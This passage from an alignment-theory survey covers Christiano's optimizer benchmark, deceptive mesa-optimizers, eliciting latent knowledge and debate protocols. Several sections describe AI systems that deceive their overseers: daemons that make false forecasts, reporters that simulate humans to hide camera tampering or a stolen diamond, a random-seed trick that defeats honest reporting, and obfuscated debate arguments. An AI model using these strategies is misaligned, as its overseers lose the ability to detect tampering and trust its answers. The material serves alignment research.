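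Local search does not need separate calls because it already proceeds in small steps. The current policy can help score the next one, as in the single-agent version of ALBA, so one training run replaces the whole sequence of calls. Dai asked what would stop an update from improving the agent at its task while making it worse at judging. Christiano suggested training on an even mixture of the task and the smaller questions that arise in judging performance on it. The agent might temporarily get worse at one, but training would improve its weighted performance across both. He saw two remaining difficulties: the questions change as the agent changes, and learning both must not be much harder than learning the task alone.

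### Searching for the worst input

Opt would be the adversary that the planner in the last section needed, one that never misses a bad input. Let B(x) be a program that measures how badly π behaves on input x. Opt(B) is then the input on which π behaves worst. For inputs of 1,000 bits, finding it takes 1,000 tests, and if π behaves acceptably on that input, it behaves acceptably on every input.

This would expose the policy that waits for the prime factors of RSA-2048. The two factors fit into 2,048 bits, so Opt could find the input with about 2,048 tests. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes a classifier that efficient attackers almost never fool, although attackers with unlimited computation can reduce it to guessing. The paper also proves that a substantial gap between the two kinds of attacker implies that there are hard problems in the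 class NP. Opt solves NP problems, so it should find the inputs that an efficient attacker misses.

Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the 2018 experiment, pointed out in the comments that Opt can find the worst input for a given policy but cannot directly find a policy whose worst input is harmless. To do that, U would have to score each policy by its worst case, which requires calling Opt inside U. Opt accepts only ordinary programs that don't call Opt. Even if it accepted such a U, a million evaluations, each with a search of 1,000 tests, would require a billion tests.

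The developers can still find a policy, search for an input on which it behaves badly, and refuse to run it if there is one. As Shlegeris noted, the worst case is then a system that does nothing. That is safe but not competitive. They could also add the bad input to the score and call Opt again. If the fifth policy passes, the search for a policy has taken about five times as much computation. But each round is only guaranteed to prevent bad behavior on one more input, and there are more than 10³⁰⁰ inputs of 1,000 bits, so five rounds may not be enough.

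### Programs that contain optimizers

A commenter called Ofer objected that a program returned by Opt might itself contain an optimizer with its own goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this mesa-optimization. Christiano had described a similar danger in *Open question* (2018). A search for an algorithm that has predicted well might return a "daemon", which has other goals and predicts well only because good predictors get selected. In the bakery chain example, M could forecast sales accurately for years, then make false forecasts when these serve its goal better.

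Christiano replied that the worst-input search would catch such a program if someone can test whether its behavior on a given input is bad. Ofer answered that a deceptive program's behavior may depend on whether people can test it. Christiano did not think this mattered, because Opt will find any input on which the program behaves badly, and a program that behaves well on every input is what people want.

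Ofer then asked whether "test" meant a single program that decides, for any input, whether the behavior is bad. He doubted that anyone could write one. Christiano said he hoped to have such a program, though he expected to get most of it from Opt. One way would be to change the original search so that it returns a program with useful auxiliary functions. He also thought that without such a test, no one could define a good reward in the first place.

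The reply is correct about the search, but the result now depends on B. Opt will never overlook an input that B marks as bad, but nothing leads it to return a bad input that B wrongly marks as fine. An order for 900 tons of flour could be a mistake, a shrewd purchase or a step towards controlling the market. To distinguish these, B needs information about why π placed the order, which is the kind of information π+ is supposed to supply. The worst-input search therefore cannot make up for a failure to find π+.

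Another idea is to prefer small programs. In *Open question*, Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task contains no daemon. If a program works out whether it should predict well, a smaller one could skip that reasoning and just predict well. Opt could look for small programs if U subtracted points for size. But Christiano had no proof. The natural proof would give a method for turning any daemon into a smaller program that does the same job, and no efficient method can do this if the daemon's code is obfuscated.

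Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, gave a conditional argument against the idea. For some varied sets of tasks, the smallest circuit may be one that learns a policy for each task and then runs it. If it learns a deceptive policy for even one task, it will behave deceptively on that task. Shah questioned the premise, since a circuit with good policies already built in might be faster than one that has to learn them. Hubinger answered that when the set of tasks is large enough, such as finding the minimum of any convex function, there is little chance of beating a method like gradient descent. Neither side proved its premise, so penalizing size doesn't guarantee a circuit that isn't deceptive.

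### Dai's complexity classes

Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by how the computation needed to solve them grows with their size. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) used these classes to compare ways of supervising AI, and Dai applied them to the search for an aligned design. In the table, a calculation is "quick" if it takes at most a fixed power of the problem's length in steps.

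| Class | What defines it | Bakery example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A quick calculation gives the answer | Does this plan earn $1 million? |
| NP | A quick calculation can confirm a "yes", given the right example | Does any plan earn $1 million? |
| co-NP | A quick calculation can confirm a "no", given a counterexample | Do all plans earn less than $1 million? |
| Σ₂P | There is a choice that works against every response | Does some plan earn $1 million whatever a rival does? |
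| Π₂P | Every choice has a response that defeats it | Can the rival defeat every plan? |

One call to Opt can answer the NP question or the co-NP question. The Σ₂P question is harder because even someone with the right plan must consider all of the rival's responses to confirm it. Most researchers believe that some problems in Σ₂P remain hard even with instant answers to every NP question, but nobody has proved this.

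This also helps explain the trouble with amplification. Irving and colleagues proved that a debate with many rounds and perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE, which contains all the classes in the table. Hubinger showed the same for a form of amplification in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) and extended the result to the larger class EXP in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020). A few calls to Opt are not known to be enough to solve every problem in either class. However, these proofs concern perfectly trained models. One commenter objected that real machines will not reach that optimum, so safety arguments based on it may not apply to them.

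Dai proposed the following classification for designers who have Opt as a black box:

| Task | Class |
|---|---|
| Build an unaligned AI | P, or at most NP |
| Confirm that a reported flaw is a flaw | P |
| Determine whether a design is aligned | NP or co-NP |
| Design an aligned AI | Σ₂P |
| Determine that aligned AI is impossible | Π₂P |
| Determine whether some aligned AI comes with a clear argument that it is aligned | NP |
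| Determine whether there is a clear argument that aligned AI is impossible | NP |

The logic is sound if a flaw is an input on which the design behaves badly. An aligned design is then one that works for every input, and asking whether one exists has the form of a Σ₂P problem. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves a close parallel for a common type of neural network. An attack here is a small change to an input that changes the network's answer. Deciding whether an attack exists is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP. Deciding whether any parameters would make the network resist all attacks on a single input is Σ₂P-complete. So for this narrow kind of flaw, designing is in a higher complexity class than checking.

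These results concern the worst case, and typical networks may be easier. Marro and Lombardi also ran seven imperfect attacks on small image classifiers and took the best result for each image. The smallest change these attacks found was on average 2% to 5% larger than the smallest that exists. Ordinary search can therefore come close to Opt, at least on small networks.

They also describe a defense that searches for an attack around each input as it arrives, which avoids having to find robust parameters. In the bakery chain, this would mean calling Opt before each decision. If each search takes 1,000 runs of the policy, using the system takes about 1,000 times as much computation, which is far too much overhead for a competitive counterpart.

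Dai's classification depends heavily on the second row of his table. If people cannot recognize bad behavior even when they have the input in front of them, confirming a flaw is no longer in P, and checking and designing become harder too. The analogy is also a poor guide to the actual amount of work, because complexity classes describe how work grows across a whole family of problems, and aligning Opt is one problem. In the comments on Hubinger's post, Shah observed that he could solve a small NP-complete problem but could not multiply a trillion numbers, although that task is in P.

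The row about clear arguments is the most encouraging. A design and a formal proof of its alignment can be written as one string of bits, so Opt could look for both at once. If they fit into ten million bits, the search takes ten million proof checks. One commenter similarly suggested having Opt find an imitation of a human researcher and a proof that the imitation will not turn against its users. But a proof checker needs a formal statement of what to prove, and nobody has written one for "trying to do what its operators want".

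### What an impossibility proof would show

Christiano was happy to work on Opt even if aligning it turned out to be impossible. He thought a proof of impossibility would clarify why the problem is hard and what a solution must look like in more complicated cases. He thought it would also give some idea of whether such results could guide action or convince skeptics.

Dai warned that aligned AI could be impossible even if no short argument proves it. Christiano replied that impossible design problems often do have such an argument, though he wasn't certain that this one would. Dai gave a counterexample from cryptography. A single researcher can find a flaw in a cipher, and people come to trust a cipher after many experts have tried and failed to break it. But nobody knows how to prove that every cipher above a certain speed is insecure, and failed attempts to design a secure one that fast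 are only weak evidence that none exists. By the same reasoning, many failed attempts to align Opt would not show that it can't be done.

An impossibility proof would apply only to designs that use Opt as a black box and stay within a given overhead. If it ruled out a constant factor, an overhead that grows as a power of the benchmark's compute might still be possible. In machine learning, designers can also use more than Opt provides, including the intermediate policies of local search. Christiano would therefore count a proof as only "slightly bad news" for machine learning, and he would next analyze a simple model of local search. He still saw a reason for concern, because one step of local search is much like generating several options and picking the best. He would be surprised if people could align local search but not that simpler procedure, although the long sequence of steps might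 help.

A solution for Opt would not necessarily work for machine learning either. If it relied on using Opt to find the worst input, it would lose its guarantee when an ordinary search, which can miss inputs, replaced Opt.

It is also unclear exactly what one would have to prove. Dai suggested looking first for an aligned AI with no limit on resources. Christiano asked what would count as a solution, and whether a fast imitation of a person would qualify. Dai thought it wouldn't, because the imitation might have the person's selfish goals, but he wasn't sure what counted as a solution to Christiano's own problem. The lack of a definition matters more for an impossibility proof than for a design, because people might recognize a good system without defining "aligned", but they can't prove that no such system exists without defining the term.

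Some later theory makes progress by treating human judgment, rather than the optimizer, as the black box. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops proofs that let a single AI convince a weaker verifier about calculations that consult human judgment. Treating judgment as a black box makes the problem precise enough for theorems, but it does not show how to align Opt.

### The brute-force version

Christiano also proposed a version without magic, in which a search through all 2ⁿ strings replaces each call to Opt. People could run this benchmark, although it would be a terrible AI. He expected this version to be easier to match because designers no longer have to treat the search as a black box.

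Searching for a 40-bit policy takes 1.1 trillion evaluations, while searching for a 30-bit overseer takes 1.1 billion, about 0.1% as many. If each evaluation takes the same compute at every level, finding a sequence of agents with 10, 20, 30 and 40 bits takes only about 0.1% more compute than finding the last agent alone.

Testing policies also takes relatively little compute. If inputs have 20 bits, testing a policy on all of them takes about a million tests. The developers could keep a list of the million best policies and test them in order until one passes. Even if they had to test the whole list, and each test took as much compute as one evaluation, the total compute needed to find a policy would only double. The method fails if every policy that performs well also behaves badly on some input, but it directly addresses the problem Shlegeris raised.

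However, each additional bit doubles the time a brute-force search takes. Finding a π+ ten bits longer than π by brute force would take 1,024 times as long, so it is no longer enough for π+ to be only "slightly more complicated" than π. The designers would need a better way to find π+, and they would still need a score for its answers and a test for bad behavior. Christiano did not consider even this version trivial. He wrote that he would feel "relatively pessimistic about aligning ML" if people could not compete with the brute-force benchmark.

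## Extracting what a trained model knows

Christiano wanted π+ to answer questions using everything π knows, but his rough account of "everything π knows" relied on π being optimal. Trained networks are not optimal, but their predictions can still draw on information that their overseers lack. If such a network is the benchmark, an aligned counterpart that ignores this information will be weaker than the network. One that uses the information without reporting it may choose plans that only look good, and its overseers will have no way to tell.

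### Judging an output without the reasons for it

Suppose a film studio trains a program to write original tunes, and a musician scores them. The program can copy a tune from a catalog of ten million recordings with a single lookup, but the musician might have to listen to every recording to find the original. If the copied tunes are better than the ones the program can write, training will reward copying.

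The musician may not recognize an obscure song even if she is a far better composer than the program. She doesn't know that the tune came from recording number 4,107,332, a fact the program used. If she did, she would need to listen to only one recording. Christiano calls this the informed oversight problem. An overseer who is more capable than an agent can still misjudge its output unless she also has the information used to choose it. The planner who scores bus timetables with the help of thousands of copies of A₀ has the same problem if none of the copies can work out why A₁ chose a particular route.

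A conventional program might keep a log of its lookups that the musician could read, but a neural network doesn't. Its overseer can see every number inside it, though the numbers have no labels explaining what they mean.

### Epistemic domination

In 2019, Christiano proposed a definition of when an overseer is informed enough. Let C be any computation, such as a program that writes tunes, and let A be a system that answers questions, such as a person with AI assistants. The definition has to express that A's answers reflect everything useful that C has computed.

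This requires a way to ascribe beliefs to both A and C. For A, Christiano asks it directly. If A answers that a tune is probably a copy, then A believes that. C may not answer questions, so we have to infer its beliefs from what it does. If a program outputs 1 for the number 97 and would have output 0 had 97 not been prime, one can say that it knows 97 is prime. If we assume a chess program is trying to win, its moves show which positions it considers strong. If we instead assume it is trying to play like a person, the same moves show what it believes about people.

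Now let X be some quantity, for instance 1 if a tune is a copy and 0 if it is original. Write 𝔼¹ for the expectations that A reports, 𝔼² for the expectations ascribed to C, and 𝔼 for those of the person comparing the two. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ of the two sets of beliefs. In other words, whatever the person learns about the beliefs of A and C, she still trusts A's.

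Suppose A puts the chance that a tune is a copy at 10%. C has just read the tune from the catalog, so a reasonable ascription gives C a belief of 99%. Let Φ be the fact that A's figure is close to 10% and C's is close to 99%. After learning Φ, a studio manager will put the chance at about 99%, so the left side of the equation is about 0.99 and the right side is about 0.10, and A does not dominate C. If A can read the log of lookups, it will also answer 99%, and learning what C believes will no longer change the manager's mind. This does not establish that A dominates C, because the equation must also hold for every other X.

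No system could meet the simpler requirement that A be more accurate than C about everything, because even good evidence moves some beliefs in the wrong direction. For example, dark clouds make rain seem more likely even on a day when it doesn't rain.

Christiano calls a question-answering system ascription universal if, for every computation C, it dominates the beliefs that any reasonable procedure ascribes to C. No fixed system can do this, because some computation will always be more sophisticated than it is. The system may therefore grow with C and use C as a hint, but Christiano wants it to be only slightly more powerful than C, the same limit on overhead that he places on an aligned counterpart.

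Universality would protect the overseer against deception. Suppose C designs a computer with a backdoor that lets an attacker take control. If the backdoor will work, a universal A will know about it. C might still fool A by luck, and developers who select among many computations may end up with one that does. Christiano proposes treating the whole selection process as the computation that A must dominate.

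### Which terms remain informal

The definition covers all reasonable ascriptions because Christiano does not assume there is a fact about what a computation really believes. One commenter objected that inferring beliefs from outputs has the same problem as inferring a person's preferences from their behavior, since very different explanations can fit equally well. The definition avoids choosing among these explanations by requiring A to match all the reasonable ones.

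But "reasonable" has no definition, and Christiano considered this the largest source of informality. His guideline is that the hard work should not be done in the process of ascribing knowledge. Otherwise, one could factor an enormous number, declare that a thermostat knows the factors, and require A to know them too. The test for the prime number is also unclear, because it depends on what a program would have done if a truth of arithmetic had been false. By "nice", Christiano meant roughly that a property is simple to define and does not depend on infinitely precise values.

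The definition also depends on who is making the comparison. Dai pointed out that the equation fails if that person has just thought of a random number, because A doesn't know it. Christiano agreed that A would need to know every fact the person knows, and hoped for a better definition without this requirement. Under the current definition, a system could be universal from the point of view of a company's engineers but not from that of its users. The test for "trying" in the interview with Filan has the same weakness.

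Christiano worried most about computations that work well for reasons nobody understands. Suppose C searches for a program that labels a large set of photographs correctly, then runs it on a new photograph. People have reason to trust the new label even without understanding the program, so A can't ignore what the program has learned. An even clearer case is a simulation that tracks every atom in a room where Alice and Bob are talking. It contains a great deal of information about Alice, but no part of it refers to her. To extract that information, A needs what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, which relates the atoms to people. He hoped that finding one would not be much harder than finding the simulation.

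### The guarded diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for ways in which that hope could fail. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault whose machinery is too complicated for people to operate. The AI chooses its actions much as the reservoir system does, using a network called the predictor to forecast what the vault's camera will show. The plan it chooses might therefore involve tampering with the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake.

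The proposed remedy keeps the predictor and the search and adds a reporter, another part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about them. If the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because it has predicted a convincing fake, its calculations must contain the information that the diamond is fake. People can then ask the reporter whether the real diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answer is "no", they can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

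The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases that people fully understand, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault and tampers with it clumsily, in the hope that it will also answer harder questions honestly. To see what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The person's net has a variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's may instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

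At least two reporters fit the training data perfectly. The direct translator looks up the predictor's variables and converts them into the person's terms. The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video and works out what a person would conclude from them.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
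|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief replaces it with a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contains cases like those in the first two rows, where the reporters agree, but the developers need an honest answer in cases like the third. If people sometimes mislabel the training cases, the human simulator has an advantage in training because it reproduces their mistakes.

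### What a solution must achieve

The report states the goal in a form very close to that of an aligned counterpart. The benchmark is a network with its loss function (a measure of its errors) and the optimizer that trains it. A solution supplies a modified network and training procedure that meet these conditions:

- Training takes a similar amount of computation.
- The finished model runs in a similar amount of time.
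- When nobody asks it a question, it performs about as well as the benchmark.
- When somebody does, it never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

The report does not quantify "similar", though elsewhere it allows only a small amount of extra computation. The last condition requires honesty about plain facts, which is narrower than intent alignment and should be easier to check. A system could meet it and still pursue a terrible goal, as long as it was honest about what its plans would do.

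Christiano and colleagues limit the condition to questions with clear answers. Suppose tiny machines control part of Bob's brain. If somebody asks him for a random number and the machines make him say "7", the reporter may attribute this to chance, because people have no better explanation for such choices. But if somebody asks him for the capital of France and a machine produces the word "Paris", saying that Bob remembered it from school would be plainly false.

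The proposed route from honest answers to an aligned counterpart starts from a benchmark system called Cakey, which is scored on how delicious its cakes are and eventually seizes power to make people give every cake a ten. The developers would first use imitative generalization, the method behind learning the prior, to find instructions that let an amplified person bake equally good cakes. Those instructions might include an incomprehensible model of the world, so a reporter would translate its predictions into plain facts, such as whether people are still alive. The amplified person would then score possible futures by whether people stay safe and keep their options open, and the developers would train a new system on those scores.

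The report tentatively attributes much of the difficulty in this plan to the reporter. Even with a perfect reporter, the new system could learn a different goal from the one the scores reward. Christiano and colleagues hoped that the techniques for making a reporter honest would also help with this problem.

### Giving people more knowledge

One strategy is to include training cases that would fool an ordinary observer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to deceive another person who is watching, and then labels the case herself. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits weakness 9, while the observer checks weaknesses 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

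However, a reporter could simulate a more careful observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would do as well as the direct translator in training, but fail when the AI finds a 101st weakness that depends on physics nobody understands.

The operator might therefore use AI assistants to learn that physics. The report grants that amplification or debate could produce honest assistants that do science very quickly. The counterexample is that gradient descent may still acquire some knowledge more efficiently than any process people can follow. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far less compute to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

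Suppose training the vault's predictor takes 100 units of computation, the developers can use only 10 more, and teaching people everything the predictor has learned would take 1,000. People's understanding will then fall short of the predictor's. A reporter that simulates the best-informed person those 10 units can produce will answer every training question correctly, but it will miss a theft that can be detected only with the rest of the predictor's knowledge. This counterexample depends on the limit on overhead, because with enough computation the assistants could presumably teach people the rest.

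Learning the prior might avoid that disadvantage, because it searches directly for the model of the world that makes people's predictions most accurate. But the best model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People could use it to predict the video and still be unable to say what happened in the vault. Researchers call this difference in basic concepts an ontology mismatch. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the center's call for new strategies, lists severe mismatches among the features that make the problem particularly hard.

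### Penalizing the wrong reporter

If both reporters give the same answers in training, the developers can try to favor the honest one, the direct translator, in some other way, such as by penalizing size. The direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary, whereas the human simulator has to contain a whole model of a person. But the dictionary may have to grow with the predictor, while the model of a person doesn't. If the human simulator needs a billion parameters and the direct translator needs a tenth as many as the predictor, a penalty on size favors the human simulator once the predictor has more than ten billion parameters.

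A more sophisticated approach is to penalize the reporter according to how much of the predictor's calculation it has to wait for. The predictor might work through events in order and produce the video last. Suppose a robber puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, steals the diamond at 2:00, and the picture tears at 3:00. The direct translator can report the theft once the predictor has reached 2:00, but the human simulator has to wait until the predictor reaches 3:00 to determine whether a person will notice. Penalizing the wait therefore seems to favor honesty, as long as the developers also penalize the reporter's own computation so that it cannot save time by redoing the predictor's work.

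In the counterexample, a more careful robber tampers with the camera at 1:55 and steals the diamond only if nobody will ever find out. At 1:55 it is already settled that people will think the diamond is safe, but not whether it will disappear. A dishonest reporter can stop as soon as it establishes *either* that the diamond will be safe *or* that people will believe it is. It therefore answers "safe" at 1:55, before the direct translator can answer. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favors the dishonest reporter.

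Despite these failures, Christiano and colleagues thought a cleverly chosen dataset might still give the direct translator a lasting advantage in speed. They left this question for further research.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* contains another counterexample, which defeats a whole group of entries. A reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a random seed. If the video would leave a person 70% sure that the diamond is there, the reporter answers "yes" in about 70% of such cases, and the internal state determines which ones. Its answers then vary with the internal state, as an honest reporter's would, but they give people no information about the diamond beyond what the video provides. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, this trick is too.

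### A theorem about feedback

Christiano and colleagues did not expect to define the problem formally before solving it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a formal definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and use it to prove that a broad class of strategies cannot guarantee success.

They describe the environment with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which. Some variables are random, some are the agent's decisions, and one is the score used in training. Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, but nobody measures it, so it is latent for the developers and the graph can have no arrow directly from sunshine to the score.

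In this framework, an agent is a function that gives a policy for every possible change in the environment. It is robustly capable if the policy is optimal after each change. Suppose the wind gauge jams at "no wind", while the developers score answers about wind against another weather station. A robustly capable agent stops relying on the gauge and infers the wind from the other measurements. Eliciting latent knowledge means finding a training strategy that produces a robustly capable agent that can answer questions about every variable and honestly reports its beliefs.

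Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behavior can guarantee such an agent, even when all the feedback is correct. In the weather example, one agent reports its best guess about the sunshine, and another reports whatever the developers would mark as correct. If the developers' marks are always right in training, both agents can earn full scores. Answers and scores alone then give no basis for preferring the honest agent, and the two may differ later, when the developers would be wrong.

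This is the general form of the table about the diamond. It supports the 2021 report's decision to look beyond behavior, but it does not rule out strategies that examine how an agent reaches its answers, or strategies that produce an honest agent most of the time. The paper also shows that in some circumstances, correct feedback does give an agent an incentive to be honest.

The theorem includes a definition of the property it concerns, which a proof about Opt would lack. Friedl and colleagues get this definition by representing an agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world. Real networks may not have beliefs in such a tidy form, so anyone applying the definition to one would first have to find its beliefs.

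### Reading answers inside a language model

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested whether information inside a network can be read when the network's output is false. The researchers fine-tuned language models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A model might add two numbers correctly unless the prompt included "Bob".

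They then trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network to predict a single fact, such as whether a statement is true. A probe takes almost no compute to run, so overhead would not be a problem. The most successful kind used logistic regression on contrast pairs, which are two versions of a prompt with opposite answers. Especially in the middle layers, the probes usually indicated the correct answer, even when the model went on to output a wrong one.

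This is good evidence that a network can represent the right answer while outputting a different one, and that a very simple reporter can sometimes find the right one. It is much weaker evidence that such a reporter would work in the vault example, because the experimenters knew the correct answers, so the truth was also what a well-informed person would have said. Although the test rules out a probe that reproduces Bob's errors, a probe that simulated a careful, well-informed person would have passed it just as a direct translator would.

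The 12 datasets also concern questions that people can state and answer in their own terms, and a model fine-tuned to give Bob wrong answers still has those terms. A predictor with no variable for the diamond would be a harder case, and a probe's success on Bob's questions doesn't show whether a weighted sum would be enough in that case.

### Whether average success is enough

Christiano and colleagues want a strategy that works however training organizes the network. Experiments can't establish that a strategy does this, because they cover only particular networks and questions. A reporter that is very accurate on average can also fail when a search selects the plans it evaluates, because the search will favor the few tampering plans that the reporter misses. Similarly, the reservoir's search favored the rare plans that corrupted the sensors unnoticed.

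According to the report, people who are optimistic about alignment in practice tend to hold one of two views. Some think honest reporting will be easy, because training on questions people can answer may generalize to the ones they can't, and severe ontology mismatches may never arise. Others expect the problem to appear, but only in systems far beyond human ability. They would train weaker systems on tasks that people can break into understandable pieces, then use those systems to help solve alignment before anyone builds the stronger ones.

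Either belief could be right, and the experiment with Bob fits the first. Average success is also enough for some uses. If a company checks a random sample of a model's answers and a probe exposes 99% of the hidden errors, the company is much better off, and no search is selecting for the 1% that the probe misses. Average success is also enough for decisions that Christiano would count as low-stakes, as long as the developers learn of the reporter's mistakes, which requires someone to open the vault occasionally and examine the diamond.

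Christiano and colleagues were unwilling to rely on this. They feared that a method that works for AI of human ability could fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and too little time to find another. They also argued that the worst case may be easier to study, because researchers can test a strategy on paper against simple imagined networks. They disagreed about the prospects. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. People who would settle for average-case success still need a way to notice when a model has advanced beyond the questions they used to test its reporter.

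## Debate and network analysis with stated efficiency bounds

The 2021 report on latent knowledge allows a "similar" amount of computation without giving a number. Researchers studying debate and network analysis have stated such limits as mathematical bounds. The debate bounds concern how much work an honest AI must do to beat a dishonest one. The network analysis bounds compare a method with random sampling, the usual way to measure how often a network fails.

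### The debate game

Irving and colleagues proposed a game in which two AIs receive a question or a proposed action and take turns making short statements. A person then judges which AI gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each AI has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and the judge may not need to understand the whole subject.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second AI reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first AI traces the function through that input, and the reviewer objects to one step, which calls a library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the company runs a different version. The judge only has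 to check which version the company runs.

Irving and colleagues proved that debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, but their proof assumes debaters with unlimited computation. When computation is limited, refuting a false argument can take far more work than making it.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report on debates with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They had no remedy for these obfuscated arguments, which they thought might seriously limit amplification as well as debate.

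For example, the Miller–Rabin test quickly shows whether a number is prime, but nobody knows a fast way to factor a large number. Suppose x is the product of two large random primes, and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor of x. Its honest opponent has run the test and knows that one of the ten claims is false, but not which one.

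If the opponent challenges a range at random, it has a one in ten chance of choosing correctly. The dishonest debater then divides that range into ten smaller ones, and after 20 rounds the opponent's chance of having chosen correctly every time is one in 10²⁰. To do better, the opponent would have to factor x, and the RSA cryptosystem relies on factoring being hard. A judge who sees only the final range finds no factor there and rewards the dishonest debater.

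### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require both sides of the supervision to be efficient. The honest debater must be able to win with a reasonable amount of computation, and the judge must need much less. They describe a task as a procedure that sometimes consults human judgment, which they treat as a black box. If the procedure takes T steps and S bits of memory, and the human judgments are always the same for the same question, their theorem gives these bounds:

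| Resource | Bound |
|---|---|
| Honest debater's computation | O(T log T) |
| Judge's computation | O(S log T) |
| Questions to people | O(1) |

The O means "at most a constant times". For a procedure with a million steps and 1,000 bits of memory, log T is about 20, so the honest debater needs at most a constant times 20 million steps and the judge needs at most a constant times 20,000 steps. The number of questions to people does not grow with the procedure. Within these limits, the honest debater always wins, even if its opponent has unlimited computation.

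Obfuscation fails here because the honest debater can work through the entire procedure and find a step where the opponent's account is wrong. A person then has to judge only that step. A human rater checking a legal contract would read a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove results for human judgments that vary at random, and for AIs that must find a solution as well as defend it.

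The theorem assumes that the debaters can consult human judgment as often as they like. In training, they would instead predict what people would say, and only the judge's questions would go to real people. A debater that predicts badly may challenge the wrong step. The debaters must also be able to write out their reasoning in a form that people could verify, given enough time.

A T log T bound meets only the most relaxed of Christiano's standards for overhead, a polynomial slowdown, because the proportional overhead it allows grows with T, though slowly. Before counting the constant, T log T is about 20 times T for a million steps and 40 times T for a trillion.

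A larger problem is that T measures a procedure people could check. Suppose a network can find a good design with a billion operations, but fully justifying it would take a trillion steps. The counterpart can't skip the justification as an unaligned benchmark can, so even a debater that met the bound exactly could need far too much computation.

The debate also continues after training, but no person takes part. Users trust one AI's output unless the other points out a flaw, so both debaters have to run every time. The single-prover protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* would remove the computation needed for the second debater.

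### Prover-estimator debate

In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues return to arguments that the debaters expand only where they disagree. One AI, the prover, answers a question and breaks it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, without finding the flaw in an argument.

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is "yes".
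2. The prover says whether that probability is too low, about right or too high, and offers a set of subclaims that would settle the question.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims. Together these imply a new probability for the original question.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
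5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debaters treat it in the same way. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimator's new probability.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains in these rounds. In the prime number example, an honest estimator runs the Miller–Rabin test and gives "x is prime" a probability of zero. When the prover offers ten ranges, the estimator answers that exactly one contains a factor and that each is equally likely. It therefore gives each claim of "no factor here" a probability of 90%, but the probability that all ten are true is still zero, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison.

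The prover picks a range and splits it into ten again, and the estimator gives each smaller range 99%. Suppose a judge can check a range of this size, and the prover says that 99% is too low. If the prover can't locate the factor, it will be right 99 times out of 100, gaining 0.01 each time, and wrong once, losing 0.99. Its average gain is zero, and the estimator never had to factor x.

### Stable arguments

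Because the estimator is allowed to be uncertain, a dishonest estimator can spread a little doubt over every part of a true argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a true argument to be stable. A set of subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is judged wrongly with probability at most ε, the conclusion comes out wrong with probability at most ρε.

Suppose the prover claims that most of 12 studies support a drug, and eight do. At least two of those eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If someone always reverses two of the eight at random, each is wrong a quarter of the time and the conclusion is wrong every time. This is the worst case, so ρ = 4.

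Suppose a dishonest estimator gives the claim a probability of 30%. To stay consistent, it must describe a situation in which the majority fails 70% of the time. By stability, it must then be wrong about at least one study by 0.7/4, or 17.5 percentage points. The prover picks that study, a person reads it, and the prover gains at least 0.175.

If the estimator instead admits that all eight studies are favorable, the implied probability of the main claim rises from 30% to 100%. Rewards in each round are ρ times as large as in the round before, so a difference of 0.7 in this earlier round is worth 0.7/4, again 0.175. This scaling keeps an estimator from gaining by lying early and confessing later.

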